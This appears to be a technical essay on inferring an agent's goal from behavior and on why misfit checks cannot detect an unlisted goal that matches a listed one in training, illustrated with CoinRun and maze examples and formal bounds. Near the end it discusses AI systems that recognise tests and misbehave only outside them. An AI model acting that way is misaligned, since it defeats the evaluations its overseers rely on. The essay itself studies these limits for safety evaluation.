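# Why a missing goal goes undetected when the candidate goals already fit an agent's training behavior

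## Inferring an agent's goal and checking whether the list of candidates is complete

Goal inference means working out what an agent, such as a shopper, an animal, a robot or a computer program, is trying to achieve from how it behaves. Economists have estimated people's preferences from their choices since at least the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2000 with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The two fields worked separately for years but arrived at nearly the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

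A route planner can give good advice even if it has travelers' motives slightly wrong, but other uses of inferred goals require more accuracy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer needs an agent's true preferences to understand the agent, but not merely to imitate it. An observer trying to understand an agent usually picks from a list of goals the agent might have, called the candidate set. The agent's true goal may be missing from this set, in which case it is called an unlisted goal. A misfit alarm is a statistical check that signals when no candidate explains the observed behavior well enough. Such alarms catch some unlisted goals, but they have trouble when a listed goal predicts the same behavior as the true one.

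### Environments, policies and reward functions

Here, an environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action in a given state. In a platform game, the state is the level's layout and the character's position, the actions include running and jumping, and the transition function is the game's physics. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it completely describes the agent's behavior. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions in a single run, starting with a state.

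A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to every step from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. Adding up these numbers along a trajectory gives its return:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, so a run that collects its reward early has a higher return than one that collects the same reward later.

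A reward function can represent a goal because it ranks trajectories from better to worse. A reward function for "reach the coin" could give 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, while one for "go right" could give a point for every bit of progress to the right. The agent doesn't need to store these numbers, because the reward function is the observer's summary of what the behavior is good at achieving. However, Skalse and Abate have found natural preferences that no reward function can express.

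Ng and Russell argued that a reward function often describes an agent's behavior far more compactly than a policy does. It also carries over to new situations. A table of what the agent does in familiar states doesn't help in an unfamiliar one, but we can combine a reward function with a new transition function to predict what the agent will do there.

### Scoring the candidates

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to learn a policy. The basic method assumes that the agent acts more or less optimally for its goal. It calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal, then selects the candidate that makes them most probable.

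The words "more or less" matter. If the observer assumed perfect play, a single fumbled jump would have probability zero under every candidate and the whole list would collapse. Most methods therefore use some model of imperfect choice. A common one is the noisy-rationality model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes a and then acts optimally. The denominator sums over all available actions a′ so that the probabilities add up to one. An action's probability grows with the exponential of β times its value, so the agent is more likely to take better actions but still sometimes takes bad ones.

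The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0, the agent chooses between actions at random, regardless of their values. When two actions differ in value by one point, it picks the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 percent of the time at β = 3. This share approaches 100 percent as β grows. The model is popular partly because this one parameter covers the whole range from random to optimal choice. But the model is crude, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference about human values needs richer accounts of how people fall short of optimal choice.

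Each candidate goal has its own Q, which gives a probability for every action the observer saw. The product of these probabilities is the candidate's likelihood. Choosing the reward function with the highest likelihood is a standard approach, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). Bayesian versions keep every candidate. They multiply each candidate's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescale the results to sum to one.

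### Why a bad list still has a winner

Both versions compare candidates only with each other. Some candidate always has the highest likelihood, and the Bayesian weights always sum to one, no matter how poor the list is.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. An agent can step left or right, and it goes left twenty times in a row. The list has two candidate goals, both of which favor going right. Each left step has probability 0.05 under goal A and 0.04 under goal B. Over twenty steps, A's likelihood is about 87 times as large as B's, so an observer who started with equal weights becomes 99 percent sure of A. Yet a coin flip would give these twenty steps a probability 10²⁰ times as large as A does. Twenty more left steps would raise the observer's confidence in A to 99.99 percent.

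Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe the general case of Bayesian updating when every model on the list is false. Each model's weight shrinks exponentially with the amount of data, at a rate set by how much worse it predicts than the best model on the list, so belief concentrates on that best model. More data of the same kind therefore makes the observer more confident without adding a goal that was missing from the list.

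Robots have made this mistake in practice. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot's list of things people might care about includes the arm's distance from the table but not from the person. Her push also changes the arm's height slightly, so the robot infers that she wants the arm closer to the table and moves it there. They say existing methods estimate which hypothesis is correct but never check whether any of them is.

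The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses the rule of inferring whichever explanation best accounts for the evidence, and Bas van Fraassen's objection that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". The rule is reliable only if the best explanation overall is usually among those people have thought of, and there is little reason to expect that.

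To score a "none of the above" entry, the observer would need the probability of the behavior given that the goal is one nobody has considered, and no formula gives that probability. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if the observer could compute it, including the entry would generally change the other candidates' weights substantially.

### Asking whether anything fits

Model criticism checks whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the data at all, which the ranking does not test. This check doesn't require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics around 1900. Physicists could see from the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies that something was wrong with the theory, years before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

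The model that ranks best among the candidates can still fail when checked against the behavior it is meant to explain. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, retell a case in which a simulated learner chooses between options and a previously good option turns bad. One model of the learner repeats earlier choices and ignores reward. A rival model repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The repeating model fits better because learners tend to repeat their choices. But when simulated, it never abandons the option that turned bad, and abandoning that option was the most important thing the learner did. Wilson and Collins discard the repeating model despite its better score, and they take the rival's weaker fit as a hint that a third, better model exists.

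That suggests a simple misfit alarm. Each candidate goal, including its β, is fitted to the observed runs and then used to simulate many sets of runs, each as large as the observed set. The observed and simulated sets are compared on some summary T, such as the average length of a run or the share of runs that end in a certain place. A candidate fails if fewer than, say, one simulated set in a hundred has a value of T as extreme as the observed one. The alarm sounds when every candidate fails. Statisticians call the comparison for a single model a posterior predictive check.

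The threshold controls the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the alarm sounds although the true goal is on the list. A false alarm requires the true goal to fail its check along with all the others, so the rate should stay at or below about one in a hundred. In practice, the rate can differ from this. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) note in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* that the usual check uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it, which can make the check poorly calibrated. They instead judge the model on data kept out of the fitting. An observer of the platform game could fit on half the runs and check on the rest.

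False alarms can also arise because each check tests a goal together with the noisy-rationality model. For example, a player who wants the coin but always jumps a moment too early makes a systematic error that random noise does not reproduce, so the check may fail even though "reach the coin" is on the list. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) concedes that there is no general rule for what to do after a failed check; it depends on what the analyst needs the model for.

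Researchers routinely run checks of this kind. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) simulated 2,000 replicate data sets from each group's winning model, with as many participants and trials as the real data. It then compared the simulated and real data on three summaries, including how often participants switched their choice. A summary passed if more than 97.5 percent of the simulated group averages lay within 0.05 of the observed average. *IR³* (2026) applies a more demanding version to language models. The researchers recovered a reward function from a model's behavior, trained a second model on it, and compared the two models. The second model kept 96 to 99 percent of the first one's gains.

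The value of β can itself reveal a missing goal. For the agent that kept stepping left, an observer who could adjust β would lower it to zero, because pure chance explains the steps better than either candidate does. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that estimates the goal and β together and treats a low β under every candidate as a sign that the list is incomplete. Their 2018 paper had already tested the idea with twelve people who corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the correction concerned something on the robot's list, and close to zero when it did not.

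### The coin, the end of the level and the wall

The alarm's weakness is easy to see in CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the run.

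An observer watches an agent play these levels and lists two candidate goals, "reach the coin" and "go right". Suppose the agent's true goal is "reach the wall". The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained seem to have learned to go right, but the researchers mention heading for a tall wall as another possible explanation of the agents' behavior.

Suppose the observer records a hundred training runs, of which 96 finish at the right-hand end and four end in an accident on the way. The observer fits "reach the coin" and simulates sets of a hundred runs, in which between 92 and 99 finish at the right-hand end. The simulated runs also match the recorded ones in length and jumps. "Go right" matches about equally well. Neither candidate fails the check, so the observer gets no warning that a goal may be missing.

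The alarm can detect some missing goals. If the agent's unlisted goal had been to stay near the start, no run would have finished at the right-hand end. Neither candidate could have reproduced that, so the alarm would have sounded at once. But an agent whose goal is the wall takes the same route as one whose goal is the coin, so every training run looks well explained even though the explanation is wrong.

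Bobu and colleagues anticipated this problem in their own method. A person may want something outside the robot's list, while the robot still explains the person's input fairly well and attributes the rest to noise. In their 2020 paper, they call this a more fundamental limitation than the small scale of their experiments. They expect that much more input, and more diverse input, would eventually include something no candidate can explain. The observer of the coin game could watch a thousand more training levels, but the coin would still be at the right-hand end, next to the wall, in all of them.

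## When two goals predict different behavior and when they do not

The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" predict different behavior if the coin sits halfway along a level instead of at the end. An agent whose goal is the coin finishes its run there, while an agent whose goal is the wall has to jump over the coin and carry on. The goals are the same as in the training levels, and only the level has changed, so whether the two goals predict the same behavior depends on the environment.

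Two goals agree in an environment if they predict the same policy there, that is, the same probability for every action in every state the agent can reach. If the predictions differ, the difference is a divergence, and the environment is a distinguishing environment for that pair of goals. The predictions also depend on the observer's model of how the agent chooses actions. An observer who assumes the agent chooses perfectly gets a set of optimal policies for each goal, because several actions can tie for best. Under that model, two goals agree when they have the same set of optimal policies.

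### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Sometimes one goal's set of optimal policies lies inside the other's, and then it matters which goal the agent has. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build their definitions around this case. Their example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. The designer intends the mouse to go to the cheese, but the mouse may have picked up the proxy goal of going to the corner. (They call the designer's goal the "true goal". Here that name belongs to the goal the agent really has, so theirs becomes the intended goal.) They call each layout of the maze a level and sort levels into two classes:

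- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return possible for the intended goal.

Suppose eating the cheese earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. A mouse that goes straight to cheese four steps away then scores 0.9³ = 0.729. If the cheese is in the corner, the quickest route to the corner is also the quickest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is four steps away in the opposite direction, a mouse with the proxy goal can go to the corner, stay there and never eat. It scores 0.729 less than a mouse that goes straight to the cheese, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.729. Another mouse with the same proxy goal might go to the cheese after visiting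 the corner, which its goal allows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because the definition requires only one policy that falls short.

At C = 0 every level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but with a larger C some levels can be neither. Suppose one piece of cheese is in the corner, five steps away, another is four steps away in the opposite direction, and the run ends at the first bite. The corner-seeking mouse gets 0.9⁴ = 0.656 instead of the 0.9³ = 0.729 it would get from the nearer piece. With C set at 0.1, the shortfall of 0.073 is too small to make the level C-distinguishing, but the level isn't non-distinguishing either, because that requires no shortfall at all.

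The definitions treat the two goals differently. Suppose the cheese is in the only corridor that leads to the corner, and the run continues after the mouse has eaten. Every mouse that takes the quickest route to the corner also reaches the cheese as soon as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing. But a mouse that wants only cheese can stop in the corridor after eating and never reach the corner, so the same level would be distinguishing if the goals' roles were swapped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether a level gives a mouse any reason to abandon the proxy goal, and this level doesn't because seeking the corner already earns the maximum reward.

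The same asymmetry applies to an observer with a list of candidate goals. The candidate takes the place of the intended goal, and the agent's unlisted goal takes the place of the proxy. In the corridor level, whether the observer can detect a missing goal depends on which goal is missing. If the only candidate is "eat the cheese", a corner-seeking mouse does nothing that conflicts with it. But if the only candidate is "go to the corner", the observer can rule it out when a cheese-seeking mouse stops halfway.

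However, containment is enough to hide the corner goal only if a candidate merely has to permit the behavior. The noisy-rationality model is stricter because it turns each candidate into definite probabilities. Once the cheese is gone, "eat the cheese" gives every action the same value, so it predicts aimless wandering. A mouse that goes to the corner in run after run doesn't fit that prediction. Under this model, a candidate completely hides an unlisted goal only if the two predict the same probabilities.

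### Goals that differ only in their numbers

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behavior fails to identify a reward function. Representational unidentifiability occurs when different descriptions of a goal predict the same behavior in every environment. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when more than one goal fits the observations so far, but observing the agent in another environment could distinguish between them.

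Amin and Singh illustrate representational unidentifiability with four states that have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Both lists produce the same optimal policies whatever the actions, the transition function or the discount factor γ. Multiplying every reward by a positive number only changes the units. Adding a constant c to every state's reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return, whatever the agent does, so the optimal policies stay the same. Amin and Singh standardize each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They prove that two reward functions are equivalent in this sense exactly when their standardized versions match.

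Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in Amin and Singh's setting, because their runs never end. It can in CoinRun, where a run ends when the agent reaches the coin. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, every step earns an extra 2 points, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking a coin one step away is then worth 10 + 2 = 12 points, while avoiding it forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is to avoid the coin.

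Rescaling the rewards doesn't change how a perfect agent behaves, but it does change how a noisy one behaves. When β = 1 and two actions differ in value by one point, doubling all the rewards raises the agent's chance of choosing the better action from 73 to 88 percent, just as doubling β would. An observer who fits β separately for each candidate goal can cancel the change by halving β, but one who fixes β in advance will treat the two versions as different goals.

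### A maze that hides part of a goal

To illustrate experimental unidentifiability, Amin and Singh draw a grid with walls in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. One explanation is that only x is rewarding. Another is that a second square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and that the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations lead to the same policy in this maze, so watching the agent for longer would not show which is correct.

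Amin and Singh then move the walls. The agent's behavior in one new maze shows that y is rewarding. Another maze shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

In that last maze, an agent that reaches a square on step n and stays there collects γⁿ⁻¹ · R/(1 − γ), where R is the square's reward and γ is the discount factor. If the agent chooses y, 4 steps away, over x, 11 steps away, then γ³R(y) is at least γ¹⁰R(x), so R(y) is at least γ⁷R(x). With γ = 0.8, the value Amin and Singh use in their simulations, y must be worth at least 21 percent as much as x. The first explanation gives y no value, so this choice rules it out.

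Suppose the agent still chose x in another maze, where x was 9 steps away and y was 4. Then R(y) could be at most γ⁵, or 33 percent, of R(x). More mazes would narrow the range further. Amin and Singh also give algorithms for choosing them.

A new maze doesn't always help distinguish two goals. If x is sealed off behind walls, an agent that values only x has nothing to gain anywhere in the maze, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that ends at y. If a candidate goal only has to permit the behavior, a visit to y doesn't show that the agent values y. The maze with x at 11 steps works because x is still within reach, and an agent that cared only about x would have gone there.

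### The reward that fits everything

The sealed maze is a local version of a harder problem, which arises with a reward function that is zero in every state of every environment. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer has seen. Amin and Singh point out that no sequence of experiments can rule out this reward function.

They class the all-zero reward as representational unidentifiability, along with changes of scale. But rescaling a reward leaves its predictions the same, whereas every behavior is optimal under the all-zero reward, so it predicts none in particular. They therefore require an algorithm to recover the agent's reward function, up to scale and a constant, only when that function is not constant. If it is constant, they accept any answer. They cannot require more, because an indifferent agent might happen to act exactly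 like one with a real goal, and an algorithm that always recognized indifference would then be wrong about the agent with the real goal.

A misfit alarm sounds when no candidate goal fits the agent's behavior. If a candidate fits whenever the behavior could be optimal for it, adding the all-zero reward to the candidate set disables the alarm, because every behavior is optimal under that reward. The alarm's false-alarm rate and sensitivity are then both zero. Vague goals also make the alarm less sensitive. For example, any route through a CoinRun level that keeps clear of the enemies fits "avoid the enemies", so a candidate set that includes this goal will seldom look incomplete.

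One way to stop the all-zero reward from fitting every behavior is to assume that an optimal agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this assumption in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An action the agent never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take, so the all-zero reward fits only an agent that sometimes takes each available action. The researchers admit that the assumption may be demanding. An agent with two equally good routes may always take the same one out of habit.

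The noisy-rationality model, by contrast, gives every available action the same probability at any β when all values are equal. The all-zero reward becomes the hypothesis that the agent acts at random, which an alarm can test like any other candidate. For the agent that stepped left twenty times in a row, this hypothesis gives that run a probability of about one in a million. It fails the test, so the alarm can still sound. An observer using this model can therefore keep the all-zero reward on the list with little effect on the alarm.

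### Moving reward around without changing behavior

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, while Skalse and Abate attach them to whole steps, so more sets of rewards can produce the same behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed β, two reward functions give the same noisily rational policy in an environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping and redistribution.

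Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward of every step to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high potential earns the agent a bonus, and leaving it takes the bonus away. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states. The agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. If the direct step earns 5 points, the step from s₀ to s₁ earns nothing, the step from s₁ to s₂ earns 6, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the detour returns 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than the 5 from the direct route.

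If s₁ has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the reward for stepping into s₁ rises by 9 points and the reward for stepping out falls by 10. The new rewards look like those of a different agent, one that gets 9 points for reaching s₁ and loses 4 for leaving. Yet the detour still returns 9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4, and the direct route still returns 5.

The same cancellation happens on a trajectory of any length. Each bonus for entering a state cancels the matching penalty for leaving it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. This holds for any transition function, so rearranging the environment cannot reveal the shaping. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

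The cancellation requires the discount factor to stay the same, so the two descriptions are interchangeable only if the agent is equally patient in the new environment. At a discount factor of 0.5, the detour returns 3 points under the original reward, which is worse than the direct route, but 9 + 0.5 × (−4) = 7 under the shaped reward, which is better than the direct route.

Whether reward can be redistributed without changing behavior depends on the transition function. When an action can have several outcomes, only the average reward affects the agent's choice, so reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to step right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves. Another could subtract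 1 point for moving straight right and give 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point. If the rewards for moving left are the same with opposite signs, the two functions predict the same behavior everywhere on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function predicts that the agent will go right and the second that it will go left.

This is the most severe form of experimental unidentifiability, and Skalse and Abate show that it can arise for any policy an observer might see. However slightly the transition function changes, there are two reward functions that both explain the policy before the change but are as far apart after it as the paper's distance measure allows. A small change in the environment may therefore greatly change how well a candidate goal predicts behavior.

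That is a worst case, and it requires rewards that can vary with the state where a step lands. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, and that most environments then also allow fewer kinds of potential shaping. This is why the only ambiguity left for Amin and Singh, who define rewards on states alone, is in the reward's units and an added constant. An observer can adopt the same restriction, but it assumes something about the agent that is false of someone who dislikes landing on a diagonal.

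Watching an agent's runs leaves more uncertainty about its reward than seeing its whole policy. As Skalse and colleagues show, even unlimited runs cannot determine the reward for steps that cannot occur in the environment. In the CoinRun training levels, the agent never touches the wall while the coin is somewhere else, because the coin is always at the wall. An observer can therefore assign any reward to that event and still match every run.

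### Which missing goals matter

Suppose the candidate set contains the first reward function from the three-state example but not the shaped one, which is the agent's actual goal. As long as the agent's discount factor stays the same, the listed candidate still predicts the agent's behavior correctly in every environment, however the states and actions are rearranged. The observer may be wrong about the role of s₁ in the agent's goal, but that error never leads to a wrong prediction. An alarm for missing goals therefore doesn't need to detect this one if the observer only wants to predict behavior.

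An unlisted goal leads to wrong predictions when it agrees with a candidate in every environment observed so far but diverges from it in another. For example, "reach the wall" is not a rescaled or reshaped version of "reach the coin", so an observer who relies on "reach the coin" will mispredict the agent's route when the coin lies halfway along.

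## Why no alarm can sound without divergence

In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that wants to reach the wall behaves exactly like one that wants to reach the coin. The alarm described earlier looks at summaries such as the length of a run or where it ends, so an observer might hope that a cleverer statistic could tell the two agents apart. No statistic can, if three premises hold:

- The alarm depends only on the observed behavior.
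- The alarm rarely sounds when the true goal is on the list. Its false-alarm rate is at most α, say 1 percent, whichever candidate is the true goal.
- Some candidate gives every possible record of behavior the same probability as the agent's unlisted goal does.

The alarm's sensitivity to that unlisted goal is then at most α.

To prove this, we can treat the alarm as a rule φ that gives each possible record D a number between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the alarm sounds on that record. An alarm with a fixed threshold uses only 0 and 1. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, define a hypothesis test in the same way. For an agent with goal g, the chance of an alarm is a sum over all possible records:

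P(alarm | g) = Σ φ(D) · P(D | g)

The goal affects this sum only through P(D | g). If every record has the same probability under "reach the wall" as under "reach the coin", the two sums are equal term by term. Because "reach the coin" is on the list, the alarm sounds for at most 1 percent of agents that want the coin, and therefore for at most 1 percent of those that want the wall.

If observers checked 1,000 agents of each kind, they could expect at most about ten alarms in each group. Even the alarms for the wall-seekers would be accidents, because the same records would have set off the alarm for a coin-seeker.

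The proof doesn't depend on how φ works. The alarm could use the average run length, the likelihood of every jump, or the output of a neural network trained on millions of runs. Kaur (2026) likewise argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the raw results of a safety test on an AI model limit how much evidence the test can provide, and that no rescoring or aggregation can raise that limit. Santos-Grueiro (2026) similarly proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two hypotheses about a model's values give the same probabilities to everything an evaluator can observe, no decision rule can do better than guessing between them, even with more data from the same tests.

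One matching candidate is enough to silence the alarm. Even if forty-nine of fifty listed goals predict the behavior badly, the alarm must stay quiet on nearly all the records that an agent with the fiftieth goal would produce, and an agent with the unlisted goal would produce the same records. Adding goals therefore never makes the alarm more sensitive to a goal that is still missing, and it may add a match that silences the alarm.

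### How much divergence an alarm needs

Two goals may also predict nearly the same behavior. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record.

"The alarm sounds" is itself an event, because it picks out the set of records on which the alarm goes off. Its probability under the unlisted goal can therefore exceed its probability under a candidate by at most the distance d between them. Since the probability under any candidate is at most α,

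sensitivity ≤ α + d

This holds for every candidate, so the nearest one gives the lowest limit on the detection rate. If the nearest candidate is at a distance of 5 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, no alarm can detect the unlisted goal more than 6 percent of the time. Adding randomness to the alarm doesn't help, because a randomized alarm is an average of alarms with fixed rules.

Combinations of candidates can lower the ceiling further. Suppose the candidates are "always go left" and "always go right", and the agent picks a direction at random on its first run and then sticks to it, so its record is equally likely to be all left or all right. Each candidate is at a distance of 50 percent from this agent, so the formula allows a sensitivity of up to 51 percent. But the alarm can sound on at most 1 percent of all-left records, because an agent that always goes left produces only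 those, and the same applies to all-right records. The true sensitivity is therefore at most 1 percent.

A theorem Kraft published in 1955 covers such cases. *Power Bounds and Efficiency Loss for Asymptotically Optimal Tests in IV Regression* (Moreira, Ridder and Sharifvaghefi, 2026) uses it to find the limits of some common economic tests. Applied to goals, the theorem implies that when an alarm has to work for a whole group of unlisted goals, the most its sensitivity can exceed its false-alarm rate is the smallest distance between any mixture of the candidates and any mixture of the unlisted goals. A mixture here means choosing a goal at random and keeping it for the whole record, as the agent with the random first run in effect does.

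The unlisted goals need mixing too, because an alarm that works for one of them may fail for another. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) illustrates this with numbers drawn from an interval, and a single step left or right also shows it. Suppose the only candidate predicts each direction with probability one half, while one unlisted goal always leads left and another always leads right. Each unlisted goal is at a distance of 50 percent from the candidate. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm's chances of sounding after a left step and after a right step can add up to at most 10 percent. An alarm that sounds 10 percent of the time after a left step can therefore never sound after a right step, so it never detects the goal that leads right. Any alarm will detect at least one of the two goals no more than 5 percent of the time.

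### When distinguishing environments are rare

Suppose the program that generates the CoinRun levels puts the coin away from the wall in a fraction a of them, and the two goals predict the same behavior in all the others. An observer records n runs, each in a freshly drawn level. We can imagine giving a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker the same n levels and the same luck. Their records can differ only if at least one of the levels has the coin away from the wall. The chance that none does is (1 − a)ⁿ, so the distance between the two goals over the whole record is limited:

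d ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For example, if one level in a thousand is distinguishing and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the limits are as follows:

| Runs | Chance of no distinguishing level | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 64% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 96% |

An observer who watches a thousand runs thus has a 37 percent chance of seeing nothing that could separate the goals. These ceilings are also generous because they assume that one distinguishing level is enough to set off the alarm, when in practice an observer may dismiss one strange run in a thousand as an accident.

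Distinguishing levels could both reveal an agent's goal to an observer and correct it during training, but they have little effect on training when they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study agents that train mostly in non-distinguishing levels and are then used mostly in distinguishing ones. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 point in a distinguishing level and nothing in the others. If distinguishing levels make up 0.1 percent of training, the policy's average return is within 0.001 of the best possible, so training that stops within that margin may leave the agent with the proxy goal.

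### What a clean record rules out

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose n runs show no misfit, and the agent would have shown one in any distinguishing level. If such levels made up a fraction a of the total, a clean record would have probability (1 − a)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The observer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that distinguishing levels make up less than 3/n of the total, which is 0.3 percent after 1,000 clean runs and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

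*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

Kaur applies the same mathematics to AI models. If a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, a tester needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer to keep the chance of wrongly clearing it below 5 percent. Rarer harms are much harder to rule out. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent, so it hardly helps distinguish the two rates.

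In the formula, n is the number of independently drawn environments, which may be far smaller than the number of runs. An observer who runs the agent a hundred times on each of ten levels has a thousand runs, but the upper limit on the share of distinguishing levels is 26 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent that a thousand independently drawn levels would give.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the levels came from. If the generator always puts the coin at the wall, an observer who watches a million levels can correctly conclude that almost none of its levels separate the goals. But a generator that puts the coin in a random place could produce levels that almost all separate the goals, and the million clean runs put no limit on that fraction. Kaur therefore separately requires that the test inputs represent the situations in which people will use the model.

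Some agents can make a sample unrepresentative by behaving differently during tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines a simple argument for trusting an AI system that has passed its tests. If a misaligned system would misbehave on each input with an independent probability of 1 percent, a thousand clean tests would reduce the odds that the system is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a system that can recognize tests may misbehave only outside them, so its rate of misbehavior during testing could be zero.

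### Why held-out runs have the same limit

The result of a posterior predictive check depends on the agent only through its observed runs, so the argument applies to it.

Checking the candidate on runs kept out of the fitting detects overfitting, which is a different problem from a missing goal. Moran and colleagues demonstrate such a check on a regression model with 100 coefficients but only 50 data points. When they let the coefficients vary too freely, the model fits the noise in those points and predicts new data badly. It passes the usual check, which measures fit on the same 50 points, but fails their holdout check.

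However, the held-out data come from the same population as the data used for fitting. Moran and colleagues call a model correct if the distribution it predicts approaches the distribution of the observations. By that standard, "reach the coin" is a correct model of an agent that wants the wall, as long as the agent stays in the training levels. It will fit new training runs as well as it fit the old ones. The held-out runs could expose the mistake only if they included levels in which the two goals diverge.

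A holdout check can also miss a divergence that does exist. In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) found that this kind of check can miss a wrong model even with unlimited data if the model gets the average of the chosen summary right. In one of their examples, a bell-curve model can fit any average but assumes the wrong spread, and the check tests only the average. By their formula, a check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate rejects this model about 33 percent of the time if the true spread is twice what the model assumes, and less than once in ten thousand tries if the true spread is half.

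Li and Huggins propose a second version that splits the data into several parts and checks each one. They prove that its sensitivity approaches 100 percent as the amount of data grows, but they count a model as wrong only if its best fit still gives the data the wrong probabilities. "Reach the coin" is not wrong in that sense as long as the coin stays at the wall.

Newer methods have the same limit. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) compares the data with a different distribution, but still takes that data from an independent holdout set. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that passing a predictive check is not enough to validate a model.

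Cosmologists face a severe version of the problem because they often have only one observation to check their simulator against. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) notes that they cannot detect that the simulator is wrong if it can produce that observation. They can be confident of an error only if the simulator cannot produce the observation or almost never does.

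### Divergence spread over several environments

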